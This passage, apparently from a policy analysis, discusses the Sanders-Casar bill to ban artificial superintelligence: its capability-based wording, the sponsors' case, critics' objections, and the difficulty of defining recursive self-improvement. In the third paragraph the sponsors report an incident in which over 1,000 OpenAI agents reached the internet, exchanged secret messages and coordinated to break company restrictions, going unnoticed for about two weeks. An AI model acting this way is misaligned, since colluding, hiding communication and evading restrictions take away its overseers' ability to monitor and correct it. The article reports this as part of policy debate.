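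Schlangen argues that AI already in use has some of these traits. The first is "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research and development, and another concerns getting round restrictions to hack into computers. The sponsors themselves said in a press release that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can break into computers in this way. Schlangen also cites the evaluation group METR, which estimated in November that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period. METR attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in research. People could dispute whether that counts as "greatly" accelerating research, but Schlangen points out that "automate" has no such qualification.

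This is a strong argument about the wording. If the bill means what it appears to mean, a company could break the law by keeping a model it already sells to hospitals and accountants, even if almost all of its customers used the model for ordinary work, because the ban depends on what a system can do. A regulator might read "automate" to mean carrying out the whole research process without people, which would exempt more of today's models from the ban, but a developer facing 20 years in prison would not want to rely on that reading.

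The sponsors have not necessarily overlooked anything, though, because they want to stop the development of advanced AI for now and regard today's models as part of the danger. In a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, they argue that the leading companies are losing control of their systems. They cite an incident in which more than 1,000 of OpenAI's agents got access to the internet, exchanged secret messages and worked together to break the company's restrictions, and they say OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. Casar complained that advanced AI is "less regulated than the average food truck". The sponsors also point out that Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic have each promised to halt or delay development if their models outgrow their safeguards, and they accuse the companies of racing ahead instead.

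Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, according to an Associated Press report that Fortune published as *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). One of them, Swante Scholz of Google DeepMind, said in a personal capacity that the most likely outcome of the current path was an existential catastrophe.

The sponsors argue that the possible harm from advanced AI is so great that the benefits don't justify the risk. That argument can hold even if advanced AI isn't single-purpose. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a technology produces 1,000 units of benefit and has a 1% chance of destroying 1 million. The expected harm is 10,000 units, so a ban that removed the whole risk would be worthwhile even if it sacrificed all of the benefit. If the chance were 0.01%, the expected harm would be only 100 units and the same ban would be a bad mistake. People who disagree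 about the bill mostly disagree about the probability of catastrophe, or about whether an American ban would reduce it.

The critics emphasise the benefits that the ban would prevent. ITIF (2026), a technology policy think tank in Washington, argues that more capable AI could speed up medical and scientific research and lower costs for families. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is closer to the sponsors. In *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* (Marcus, 2026), he accepts that a temporary pause may be necessary, even one lasting years, and supports a federal AI agency, but he opposes a permanent ban by the United States alone. The sponsors answer that the bill would also commit the country to seeking international agreements and using export controls to prevent superintelligence elsewhere. Those agreements would face the inspection problems that Vaynman and Volpe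 describe.

The new department would have to supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, and the sponsors' summary mentions "conducting unauthorized cyberattacks". But whether an attack is authorised depends on the user, not the model, so removing the ability would also take it away from penetration testers.

When the bill appeared, the Associated Press gave it little chance in the Republican-controlled Congress. In November, Casar called for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build better AI systems. Schlangen points out that the current bill uses that term once and never defines it. A definition would be hard to write because much of the work of building an AI model is ordinary programming, data analysis and running experiments. Researchers looking for faults in existing models do the same kinds of work.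 A ban on using AI for these tasks inside the leading laboratories would be easier to enforce than a ban on models capable of them, because an inspector could check what the laboratories were doing. It would also let everyone else keep using the models.
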